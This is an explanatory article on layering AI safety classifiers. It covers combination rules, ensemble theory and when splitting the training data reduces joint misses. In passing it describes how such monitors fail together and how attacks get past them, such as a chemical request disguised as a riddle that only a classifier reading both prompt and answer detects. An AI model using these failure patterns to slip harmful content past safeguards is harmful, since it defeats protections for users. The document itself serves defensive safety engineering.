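# Training stacked AI safety classifiers on separate data: the tradeoff between accuracy and independent errors

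## What stacked safety classifiers are and why their training data might be divided

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models to the public often place several safeguards around the model in series. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers and the rule that combines their verdicts form a stack.

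Safety classifiers are stacked so that one may catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that they make errors on different cases, and shared training data is an obvious reason for them to make errors on the same ones. Training each classifier on its own examples might help, but it leaves each with less data unless someone pays for more.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

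To build a safety classifier, developers typically collect texts, have people or another model label them as harmful or harmless, and train a model to predict the label. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a set of guardrails for Bangla chatbots, is a small example. Its developers trained a simple statistical classifier on 1,664 labeled prompts and used another 348 to choose the thresholds. In their experiments, the system refused any prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more. It sent lower-scoring prompts to review if the classifier was too uncertain about their category, and let the rest pass. The developers also kept a stricter setting, which refuses prompts scoring 0.35 or more, for deployments that need to catch more unsafe prompts.

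Lowering the threshold from 0.43 to 0.35 reduces misses and increases false alarms without changing the classifier itself. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that a layer fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, misses expose users to unsafe content, while false alarms block safe content and make the product worse to use.

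How many more false refusals it takes to reduce misses depends on the kind of harm. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) tested a detector for models that handle both text and images. Across a range of thresholds, most kinds of unsafe request stayed fairly easy to separate from harmless ones. For one kind, though, reducing misses meant accepting many more false refusals, a weakness that an overall miss rate can hide.

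A miss rate also means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate, so researchers often fix the false-alarm rate first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, set thresholds at which its classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) set most of its thresholds to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. It found that these thresholds did not block the same 1% of other collections of harmless text, so small differences between published error rates may not be meaningful.

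### Where the layers sit

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists several points where developers can monitor a model: its inputs, its internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering, and its outputs. A prompt classifier runs before the model has produced anything, so it can stop a request early, but it can use only the request. A response classifier scores the output without seeing the request.

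An exchange classifier reads both the user's prompt and the model's answer, which is necessary to detect some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a chemical procedure as a riddle, with poetic names in place of the ingredients. The answer looks harmless by itself, and the attack is recognizable only when the riddle and the answer are read together.

A layer can also be a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input. Activations are the large arrays of numbers that the model computes while processing text. Because the model computes them anyway, running such a classifier takes very little extra computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI retrains and retunes these classifiers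 for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

### Three rules for combining verdicts

Take two layers, A and B. Each misses 5% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and for the moment their errors are independent. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

Under a veto rule, the stack blocks a case if any layer flags it. A harmful case gets through only if both layers miss it, so the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer misses, is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. A harmless case passes only if neither layer flags it, so the stack blocks 1.99% of harmless cases, almost the sum of the two layers' rates. With ten such layers, it would block 9.6%. To bring the two-layer stack back to 1%, a developer has to raise the thresholds and accept more misses in each layer, which raises the joint miss rate above 0.25%.

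In an escalation cascade, a first layer passes suspicious cases to a second, which takes part in the final decision. If the stack blocks a case only when both layers flag it, 9.75% of harmful cases get through, which is more than with either layer alone, but false alarms fall to 0.01%.

In practice, developers would use different settings. A flag from the first layer leads only to a second check, so they can set its threshold very low. If layer A now misses 1% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones, the cascade as a whole misses 5.95% of harmful cases and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. The second layer, which takes more computation, runs on only about a tenth of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report roughly that share for one of their cascades, which they built mainly to save computation.

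The third rule is to average the scores and compare the mean with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6 and the stack blocks the case; scores of 0.6 and 0.2 average 0.4 and the case passes. A veto would block both cases, and a cascade that needs confirmation would block neither. When every threshold is the same, averaging always blocks a case if both scores reach the threshold and never blocks it if neither does. In the example with A and B at their original settings, the miss rate for averaging is therefore between 0.25% and 9.75%. Where it falls in that range depends on how far each score is from the threshold when the layer is wrong, which the two layers' error rates don't measure.

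Real stacks mix these rules. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI runs a first tier of fast classifiers that check only whether a conversation involves either topic. A flag from any of them sends the content to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block it. The first tier therefore follows the veto rule, since one flag is enough to send content on, but the second tier has to confirm before the content is blocked.

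Independent errors are not always an advantage. If A and B each miss 5% of harmful cases, a veto stack misses 0.25% when their misses are independent and 5% when they miss exactly the same cases. A cascade that needs confirmation also misses 5% when the misses are identical, but 9.75% when they are independent. When both layers must agree, independence therefore lets more harm through, though it reduces false alarms. The hope of catching more harm by dividing the training data applies mostly to vetoes, including the "any flag will do" step inside a cascade.

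### The argument for layers, and its condition

The drop from 5% to 0.25% illustrates the argument for stacking, a strategy security engineers call defense in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states more generally that if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m<sub>i</sub>*, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability equal to the product of all the *m<sub>i</sub>*.

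Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together once in ten cases, and the single safeguard would be the better choice.

Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind appeals to defense in depth in its plans against misuse, and that OpenAI names it as a core principle of its approach to safety. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers are adopting the strategy, but add that attackers can still get through several layers by designing an attack to break each one in turn.

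Dung and Mai study methods for making AI systems safe through training and design, not classifiers. They judged by argument, without measurements, which of seven methods were prone to which of seven ways of failing, and found that the methods easiest to adopt share nearly all of theirs. That finding is little evidence about classifiers, but the arithmetic still applies to them. So does the recommendation that researchers should often prefer a method that fails differently from the others to a more reliable one that fails along with them. Dividing training data between classifiers follows the same reasoning, since it gives up some reliability in each layer in the hope that their failures will coincide less.

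Alotaibi and Ahmed note that multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only when their misses are uncorrelated, and that a more general formula also covers correlated misses. They add that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, so correlation reduces the benefit without eliminating it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives figures that roughly indicate how much the misses of two checks can overlap. On deliberately difficult biology cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 87.7% at the prompt, 89.7% at the model's output and 94.8% overall. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check flags it, and both checks cover the same cases, independent misses would have given 98.7%. For cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9% at the prompt, 79.8% at the output and 80.6% overall, compared with about 95% if misses were independent.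 On that reading, checking the prompt as well as the output added less than one percentage point for cybersecurity. These figures are only a hint, because the same monitoring system performs both checks and a hard case is likely to be hard at both points.

OpenAI has acted at least partly on the worry that safeguards will fail together. For biological risks, it trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This leaves open how far to separate the classifiers from one another.

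### Four ways to supply the training data

Suppose a developer has 40,000 labeled exchanges and wants to train two classifiers for a veto stack. The simplest option is to train both on all 40,000. Any difference between the classifiers must then come from something other than the examples, such as the pretrained model each one starts from (its backbone).

The developer could instead draw a random sample for each classifier. If each sample has 30,000 of the 40,000 examples, the two samples will share about 22,500. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe overlapping samples as the textbook case in the study of ensembles, which are combinations of models, and give the shared data as one reason the models' errors are correlated.

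A disjoint partition goes further and divides the pool into parts that share no examples, here 20,000 for each classifier. Separate sourcing means collecting each classifier's examples from a different place, and possibly having different people label each set. For instance, one set of 20,000 might come from logged user conversations and the other from testers whom the developer pays to attack the model.

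These methods differ in which flaws the two classifiers still have in common.

| Way of supplying data | Examples per classifier | Chance gaps in the sample | Blind spots of the source | Mistakes of the labeling team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pool for both | 40,000 | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Overlapping random samples | 30,000 | Partly shared | Shared | Shared |
| Disjoint partition of one pool | 20,000 | Mostly separate | Shared | Shared |
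| Separate sourcing | 20,000 | Separate | Separate, if the sources really differ | Separate only if different people label |

Chance gaps occur in any finite sample. If the pool contains just three examples of a rare trick for disguising a harmful request, a random split puts all three in the same half one time in four, leaving the other classifier with none to learn from. Under a veto that may not matter, because only one classifier needs to recognize the trick. Splitting the pool gives the two halves different gaps, but each half has more gaps than the pool had, and any trick absent from the pool is absent from both.

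A random split leaves the other flaws in both halves. If the whole pool comes from English-language conversations, a classifier trained on either half will learn little about attacks in Bangla, and the developer has to find examples elsewhere. If the labeling team has misunderstood a rule and marks a certain kind of dangerous question as harmless, both halves will contain that mistake in equal proportion. Hiring another team could remove it, though perhaps not as reliably as the developer would like. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic software experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.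 Labeling is different from programming, but two teams with similar backgrounds and the same written policy are in much the same position.

Stacked classifiers can also have something in common that no choice of training data can change. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the classifier that judges prompts and responses shares no training data with the two small classifiers that read the model's activations, but all three operate on the same language model. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that an input which pushes this model away from its usual safe behavior may disrupt several safeguards at once.

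Dividing the training pool gives each layer fewer examples, so each will probably miss more harmful cases, but their misses may overlap less. Suppose that with the full pool each layer misses 5% of harmful cases, and layer B misses 60% of the cases that layer A misses. Then 3% of harmful cases get past both layers. If training on half the pool raises each layer's miss rate to 6%, dividing the pool reduces that share only if layer B now misses fewer than half of the cases that layer A misses. Whether division helps therefore depends on how much accuracy each layer loses and how much less correlated their errors become.

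## Theory of averaged classifiers: ambiguity, bias, variance and covariance

Researchers in the 1990s worked out exactly how the accuracy of each classifier trades off against the correlation between classifiers when a stack averages their scores. The members of the ensembles they studied were neural networks and linear regressions, but the algebra applies to any models that output a number, including safety classifiers.

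### How disagreement lowers the error of an average

Let *y* be the correct score for a prompt, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The members give scores *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f<sub>M</sub>*, with mean *F*, and a score's error is its squared distance from *y*. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a relation between the error of the mean and the errors of the members.

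Split each member's error at the mean, so that *f<sub>i</sub>* − *y* = (*f<sub>i</sub>* − *F*) + (*F* − *y*). Squaring both sides gives

(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *y*)² = (*f<sub>i</sub>* − *F*)² + (*F* − *y*)² + 2(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *F*)(*F* − *y*).

Now average over the members. The last term disappears, because the scores' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(*F* − *y*)² = average of (*f<sub>i</sub>* − *y*)² − average of (*f<sub>i</sub>* − *F*)².

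The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their ambiguity, which is the average squared distance between their scores and the mean score. Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, prove the same result for weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one.

Suppose three classifiers score one harmful prompt 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative.)

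| Classifier | Score | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The mean score of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16, which is the members' average error of 0.22 minus their ambiguity of 0.06. Averaging therefore never does worse than the average member, but it can do worse than the best one. Classifier A alone has an error of 0.01 on this prompt, but the developer doesn't know in advance which classifier will be right.

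The formula for the ambiguity does not include the label *y*, so a developer can measure the ambiguity on unlabeled traffic, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out. They also note that the members' average error is always at least as large as their ambiguity, so if the members disagree strongly, some of them must be wrong. The members may still be wrong when they agree, for example if they learned from the same mislabeled examples.

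Krogh and Vedelsby conjectured that giving an ensemble's members different training data could raise their ambiguity by more than it raised their errors. They tested this with five small neural networks and 200 examples of a simple square wave. When each network left out a different 40 examples and trained on the other 160, the ensemble did about as well as when every network trained on all 200. In other setups, one arrangement or the other did better, and they concluded that it was unclear when leaving data out would help.

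### Averaging over possible training sets

Ambiguity describes classifiers that already exist, but a developer choosing how to supply the data needs to know what error to expect before training them. This expected error is an average over many hypothetical repetitions, in each of which the developer collects the 40,000 labeled exchanges afresh, retrains the classifiers and scores the same prompt. A classifier's bias is the gap between its average score over these repetitions and the correct score. Its variance is the average squared distance between its individual scores and that average. The covariance of two classifiers measures whether their scores rise and fall together across repetitions.

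Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, expressed the expected error of an ensemble in terms of these three quantities and the noise in the labels. The derivation starts from the fact that the expected squared error of any estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. The bias of the mean score is the average of the members' biases. The variance of the mean score contains *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances, each divided by *M*². Put together, and with the noise term that Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give in a footnote, this becomes

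expected squared error = (average bias)² + (1/*M*) × average variance + (1 − 1/*M*) × average covariance + noise.

For a safety classifier, bias is the error that would remain however often the developer drew a new sample from the same source. Gaps in the source and mistakes by the labeling team both cause bias, but the developer won't see the labeling mistakes if the same team labels the test set.

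The formula averages the biases before squaring them, so opposite biases can cancel. If half of all labelers would call a borderline prompt harmful, its correct score is 0.5, and two classifiers whose average scores on it are 0.3 and 0.7 have no bias as a pair. Biases can't cancel on a clearly harmful prompt, because its correct score is 1 and no score can be higher. Any bias is therefore negative, and averaging a bad classifier with a good one reduces the bad one's bias but can't eliminate it.

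Variance comes largely from chance gaps in the sample, and random choices during training, such as a neural network's starting weights, add to it. Covariance arises when both classifiers learn from the same sample and so share its gaps. A common backbone can add to covariance if the imagined repetitions of training also replace the backbone. Noise is disagreement among labelers about the correct label, and averaging classifiers does not remove it.

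The number of members determines the weights of the variance and the covariance in the error. With two members, the variance and the covariance each have a weight of 50%. With ten, the variance has a weight of 10% and the covariance 90%. Adding members trained on the same data therefore soon stops helping, because the error can't fall below the covariance between them.

In practice, a developer has only one pool of data. In *Efficient Estimation of Generalization Error and Bias-Variance Components of Ensembles*, Mahajan, Gupta and colleagues (2017) train about 25 classifiers on random subsets of one dataset and use the spread of their scores to predict the error of larger ensembles. Their method treats the dataset as fixed, so it doesn't account for gaps in the dataset as a whole.

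### What a disjoint partition does to the variance

If the pool is a random sample from some source, its two halves are independent samples from that source. Two classifiers that learn from different halves then have no covariance, provided that the random choices in their training are independent too. In *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*, Meir (1995) makes this the main argument for splitting. Real pools may not be random samples. If one tester wrote fifty variants of the same attack, a random split puts some of them in each half, so the halves are not independent.

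Against the lost covariance stands the higher variance of each member. Suppose that a classifier trained on *n* examples has variance *c*·*n*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *c* is a constant and *a* measures how quickly more data makes the classifier's scores more stable. A member trained on *n*/*M* examples has variance

*c*·(*n*/*M*)<sup>−*a*</sup> = *c*·*n*<sup>−*a*</sup>·*M*<sup>*a*</sup>.

Averaging *M* independent members divides this variance by *M*, which leaves *c*·*n*<sup>−*a*</sup>·*M*<sup>*a*−1</sup>. The factor *M*<sup>*a*−1</sup> is the ensemble's variance relative to that of one classifier trained on the whole pool.

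| Members | Examples per member | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 |

When *a* = 1, variance falls as 1/*n*, and splitting the data between two classifiers gains nothing over training one classifier on all of it. Halving the data doubles each member's variance, and averaging two independent members brings the variance back to that of the single classifier. The split lowers the variance only for learners whose variance falls more slowly than 1/*n*.

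A developer who wants two classifiers anyway should compare the split with two classifiers that both learn from all 40,000 examples. If *v* is the variance of one such classifier and ρ the correlation between their scores over the imagined repetitions, their mean has variance *v*(1 + ρ)/2. The split gives *v*·2<sup>*a*−1</sup>. It has the lower variance only if ρ exceeds 2<sup>*a*</sup> − 1, which is 0.41 for *a* = 0.5 and 0.74 for *a* = 0.8. For *a* = 1 the split can never win, and it loses whenever random choices in training make the two full-data classifiers differ at all. (This ρ describes how scores vary between training sets. It is not the error correlation φ, which describes misses on the same cases.)

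Measuring ambiguity is not enough to tell whether splitting the data improves the ensemble. Suppose *a* = 1 and a classifier trained on the full pool has variance 0.04. Two identical classifiers have no ambiguity, and their mean has variance 0.04. After a split, each member has variance 0.08 and their expected ambiguity rises to 0.04, but the variance of their mean is still 0.04. Brown and colleagues show that, in general, the members' variance enters both their average error and their ambiguity, so a change that makes them noisier raises both.

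### When bias cancels the gain

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the members share. If training on a smaller sample makes this bias worse, splitting the data adds error that the variance calculation does not include.

*Learning to Infer* (2026) illustrates this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It averages estimates from separate blocks of 250 to 2,000 examples each. As blocks are added, the error of the average levels off, while an estimate computed from all the data together keeps improving. According to the paper's theory, which applies to models with a modest, fixed number of parameters, the extra error from splitting is negligible as long as the number of blocks is much smaller than the number of examples in each. For such a model, splitting 40,000 examples in two would be very safe, since the number of blocks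 would not equal the number of examples per block until there were 200 of each. The theory does not cover a classifier fine-tuned from a large language model.

As the data is split into more subsamples, averaging gets worse sooner for methods that deliberately accept some bias. One such method is the LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks its coefficients toward zero to cope with many inputs and few examples. *Distributed Estimation and Inference with Statistical Guarantees* (2015) applies it to 1,400 examples with 1,500 inputs, and the average of the separate estimates gets sharply worse as the number of subsamples grows. Correcting each estimate's bias before averaging largely avoids the problem if the number of subsamples stays small enough. Safety classifiers may have a similar problem, since developers often use techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

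Splitting the data can reduce variance when an estimator's variance falls slowly with sample size, but bias limits the gain. In isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, variance shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−2/3</sup>. Averaging two fits, each trained on half the data, would therefore give about a fifth less variance than one fit on all of it. *Divide and Conquer in Non-standard Problems and the Super-efficiency Phenomenon* (2016) studies averages of this kind and identifies the estimator's bias as what determines how much splitting can help.

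### Small samples and noisy labels

Meir computed both sides of the tradeoff exactly for linear regression with many inputs. The table below gives values from his formulas for 1,000 inputs, a linear target and label noise as strong as the signal. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Examples in the pool | One model on all the data | Average of two models on half each |
|---|---|---|
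| 500 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 |

With 500 examples, the split nearly halves the error. Because there are fewer examples than inputs, the regression can fit the noise in its labels perfectly, and a model with half the examples has less noise to fit. With 4,000, the single model is clearly better, because the variance falls faster than 1/*n* in this range. With 100,000, the two are almost equal, as expected when *a* = 1. Meir found more generally that splitting helps when data are scarce and noisy, and that one model trained on all the data is always better once the number of examples per input exceeds the number of subsets.

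Tuning a single model trained on all the data is a simpler way to get the gain at 500 examples. *Learning with ensembles* (Sollich and Krogh, 1995) analyzed linear models trained on partly overlapping samples, with a penalty on large coefficients to stop them from fitting noise. Smaller, less overlapping samples helped when the penalty was too weak but not when it was too strong. At best, a very large ensemble matched the error of a single model trained on all the data with exactly the right penalty. In one example with a weak penalty, the paper's formula implies that each member should leave out about 27% of the pool, far less than it would in a disjoint partition.

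They also considered randomness in training itself, which makes models differ even when they are trained on the same data. With enough of this randomness, training the ten members of an ensemble on smaller samples only raised the error. The ensemble could still beat the best single model, because averaging removed some of the randomness. Neural network training has this randomness, so a developer can get some of the benefit of an ensemble without dividing the pool of training data.

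In two later analyses, the balance depends on noise. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) uses a simplified model of a neural network with very many parameters to compare an ensemble trained on one dataset with a pair trained on separate halves. Training on separate halves gives a lower error when the labels are noisy and a higher one when they are clean. *Bagging in overparameterized learning* (2022) compares disjoint parts of the data with overlapping random subsamples, for linear models that fit their training data as closely as possible. Using enough overlapping subsamples of a suitable size could reduce the error at every noise level. Disjoint parts sometimes gave no improvement, even with the best number of parts, when examples outnumbered inputs and the signal was strong.

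None of this work examined fine-tuned language models, so it doesn't show whether 40,000 labeled exchanges are few or many. It suggests that a developer should tune each classifier properly before concluding that splitting the data helps, since some of the apparent gain may come only from correcting overfitting.

### Diversity under other measures of error

Squared error is convenient for algebra, but developers usually train classifiers on other losses, meaning other measures of error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, show that the same structure holds for a wide family of them:

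expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Diversity here is the expected ambiguity, with the loss in question, instead of squared distance, measuring how far each member is from the ensemble. The result requires an averaging method that matches the loss. For squared error, that method is the ordinary mean.

For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the matching method is to average the scores' log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. For the harmful prompt with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the members' average cross-entropy is 0.607. Averaging the log-odds gives a combined score of 0.642 and a cross-entropy of 0.443, so disagreement reduces the loss by 0.164. If the prompt were harmless, the two losses would be 1.192 and 1.028, but the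 reduction would still be 0.164.

When a stack takes the plain mean of the probabilities, the benefit of disagreement depends on whether the prompt is harmful, so a developer can no longer work it out from unlabeled traffic. In this example, the mean score is 0.6, and disagreement lowers the cross-entropy by 0.096 if the prompt is harmful and by 0.276 if it is harmless. Wood and colleagues prove that the plain mean still never has a higher cross-entropy than its members' average.

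Wood and colleagues argue against maximizing diversity, because steps that raise it usually change bias and variance too. They trained ensembles of small and larger neural networks to recognize handwritten digits. The ensembles of small networks were more diverse, but those of larger networks performed better because each network was more accurate. When only the number of networks changed, diversity tracked the ensemble's improvement almost perfectly. The relationship was much weaker in decision-tree experiments that also changed the capacity of the trees. Splitting a pool of training data changes both the number of members and the quality of each, so diversity alone is a poor guide to whether the split helped.

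Their theory also limits what a random partition can achieve. When the members are models of the same kind and learn from the same source, diversity can't exceed their average variance, and the ensemble's bias equals the members' average bias. Members of different kinds have different average scores, and combining them reduces the bias below that average. By the same algebra, combining classifiers that learn from truly different sources should also reduce it, which is an argument for separate sourcing but not for a random split.

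### When disagreement hurts

A deployed stack must either block a case or let it pass. Zero-one loss measures only whether that decision is right, and the corresponding way to combine classifiers is by majority vote. Under this loss, disagreement among the classifiers can raise the error as well as lower it.

Suppose three classifiers, each with a threshold of 0.5, vote on a harmful prompt. If they score it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, two flag it and the majority is correct. The members' average error is one-third and the ensemble's error is zero, so disagreement has helped. If the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, only one classifier flags the prompt and the majority is wrong. The members' average error is then two-thirds and the ensemble's error is one, so disagreement has hurt. Wood and colleagues call these cases "good" and "bad" diversity, following earlier work by Brown and Kuncheva. They prove that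 under zero-one loss the effect of diversity depends on the correct label, however the classifiers are combined.

Even when classifiers make independent errors, a majority vote can do worse than a single classifier on prompts that each is likely to miss. If each of three classifiers has a 90% chance of catching a harmful prompt, the vote catches it 97.2% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the vote catches it 35.2% of the time. This matters for safety because attackers look for prompts that classifiers are likely to miss.

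### Why a veto is different

A veto lets any single layer block a case, unlike an average or a majority vote. If every layer has the same threshold, the stack blocks a case whenever the highest score reaches that threshold. Three independent classifiers that each have a 40% chance of catching a prompt together catch it 78.4% of the time under a veto.

The variance that averaging removes can help a veto, which blocks a prompt if any classifier scores it above 0.5. Suppose two classifiers are trained on independent samples, and each one's score for a certain harmful prompt is normally distributed with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. Each has about a 16% chance of scoring the prompt above 0.5, so a veto has a 29% chance of blocking it. The average of the two scores has only about an 8% chance of exceeding 0.5, because averaging pulls it toward 0.4, which is below the threshold. A harmless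 prompt with the same expected score would face the same 29% chance of a false alarm under the veto.

The finding that a split gains nothing when *a* = 1 therefore applies to averaged scores and doesn't carry over to a veto. Bias, variance and covariance describe how far scores are from the correct answer and how they move together. The joint miss rate of a veto stack depends on how often every score falls below its threshold on the same harmful case, and classifiers with the same average squared error can differ widely in how often that happens.

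## Theory of layers that can each block: when divided data lowers the joint miss rate

When either of two layers can block a case, the rate at which harmful cases get past both depends on each layer's miss rate and on the correlation between their misses.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Let layers A and B miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of harmful cases, and record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The covariance of the two records is the share of cases that both layers miss, minus *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. Each record has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The error correlation φ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so rearranging gives

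joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + φ·√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend this more general formula for correlated misses. Its first term is the joint miss rate of independent layers, and the second is the excess due to correlation.

Suppose two classifiers both learn from all 40,000 labeled exchanges, each misses 5% of harmful cases, and φ is 0.6. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are illustrative.) The stack misses 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3.1% of harmful cases, about 12 times the 0.25% that independent layers would miss. Layer B misses 62% of the cases that layer A misses.

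A developer can't work out the joint miss rate from the two layers' individual miss rates alone. Two layers that each miss 5% could together miss anything from 0% to 5%. Medicine has the same problem. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, manufacturers of diagnostic tests typically don't report how the results of different tests depend on each other, and researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics.

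Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of layers with different miss rates. φ can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of layered checks on the actions of AI agents, gives the maximum for *p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>2</sub> as

√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))).

If one layer misses 5% and the other 10%, the maximum correlation between their misses is 0.69. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing when either layer can block. The 0.6 in the running example is close to the highest value Yang measured between two language models judging the same actions.

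### The break-even correlation

Now suppose the developer gives each classifier a different 20,000 examples, and each one's miss rate rises from 5% to 6%. The size of this rise depends on the classifier's learning curve. The joint miss rate becomes 0.0036 + 0.0564φ, which is below 3.1% only if φ is below the break-even correlation of about 0.49.

In general, let *J* be the joint miss rate when both layers train on the whole pool, and let *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> be their miss rates after the split. The break-even correlation is

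φ* = (*J* − *q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)*q*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)).

The table gives its value when each layer misses 5% with the full pool.

| Each layer's miss rate after the split | φ* if φ was 0.3 | φ* if φ was 0.6 | φ* if φ was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 6% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 8% | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

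If dividing the data raises each layer's miss rate slightly, φ has to fall by roughly the same factor to keep the joint miss rate from rising. For example, if the miss rate rises from 5% to 6%, φ must fall to about five-sixths of its old value, or a little less. If halving the data doubles the miss rate from 5% to 10%, φ has to fall from 0.6 to 0.23. Above a miss rate of 17.6%, the joint miss rate would exceed the original 3.1% even if the misses were independent, because 17.6% squared is 3.1%.

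### Why disjoint data leaves some correlation

Classifiers with no training example in common will still tend to miss the same inputs if some inputs are hard for any classifier trained on data from that source. Suppose each layer has a 1% chance of missing any given input in the easiest 90% of harmful inputs, and a 41% chance for the other 10%. These are chances over the possible training samples that the developer could have drawn. Each layer then misses 5% overall. If the two layers have separate samples, their misses on any one input are independent, so together they miss

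0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7%

of harmful inputs. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% expected from multiplying the overall miss rates, and φ is about 0.30. Nearly all of the joint misses are in the hard tenth.

The idea comes from Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They proved that programs written separately to one specification fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard. The average rate at which two programs both fail exceeds the rate expected under independence by the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is 1.44 percentage points in this example.

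Sharing the training data raises the joint miss rate further. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, derived this increase for two programs debugged with test suites. If both programs go through the same suite, the chance that they fail together rises by a term that measures how much the suite's effect varies from one possible suite to another. With separately drawn suites, this term disappears, but the variation in difficulty remains. If we treat a training set as a test suite, the 3.1% in the running example breaks down as follows.

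| Source of joint misses | Both layers train on the same 40,000 | Each layer has its own 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence between independent layers | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Some inputs are harder than others | 1.44% | 1.44% |
| Both layers learned from the same sample | 1.41% | 0% |
| Total | 3.10% | 1.69% |

The right-hand column requires 80,000 examples. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, prove that replacing a shared influence with two independent ones never raises the average rate of joint failure when both versions come from the same kind of process. Their proof assumes that the change doesn't affect either version's own chances of failure. A developer can meet that condition by collecting a second set of 40,000 examples, but not by splitting the first set in half.

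Whether a split lowers the joint miss rate depends on how concentrated the difficulty is in a few inputs. If the split raises every chance of a miss by a fifth, to 1.2% for the easy inputs and 49.2% for the hard ones, each layer misses 6% and the two together miss 2.4%, compared with 3.1% from sharing. Suppose instead that only 4% of harmful inputs are hard, and that each layer trained on the full pool has a 77% chance of missing those and a 2% chance of missing the rest. Each layer still misses 5% overall. If the split again raises every chance by a fifth, the layers together miss 3.5%, which is worse than sharing. The correlation is then 0.55, above the break-even value, although the halves have no example in common. On any one input, raising each layer's chance of a miss by a fifth raises the chance of a joint miss by 44%, which adds the most joint misses where the chance was already high.

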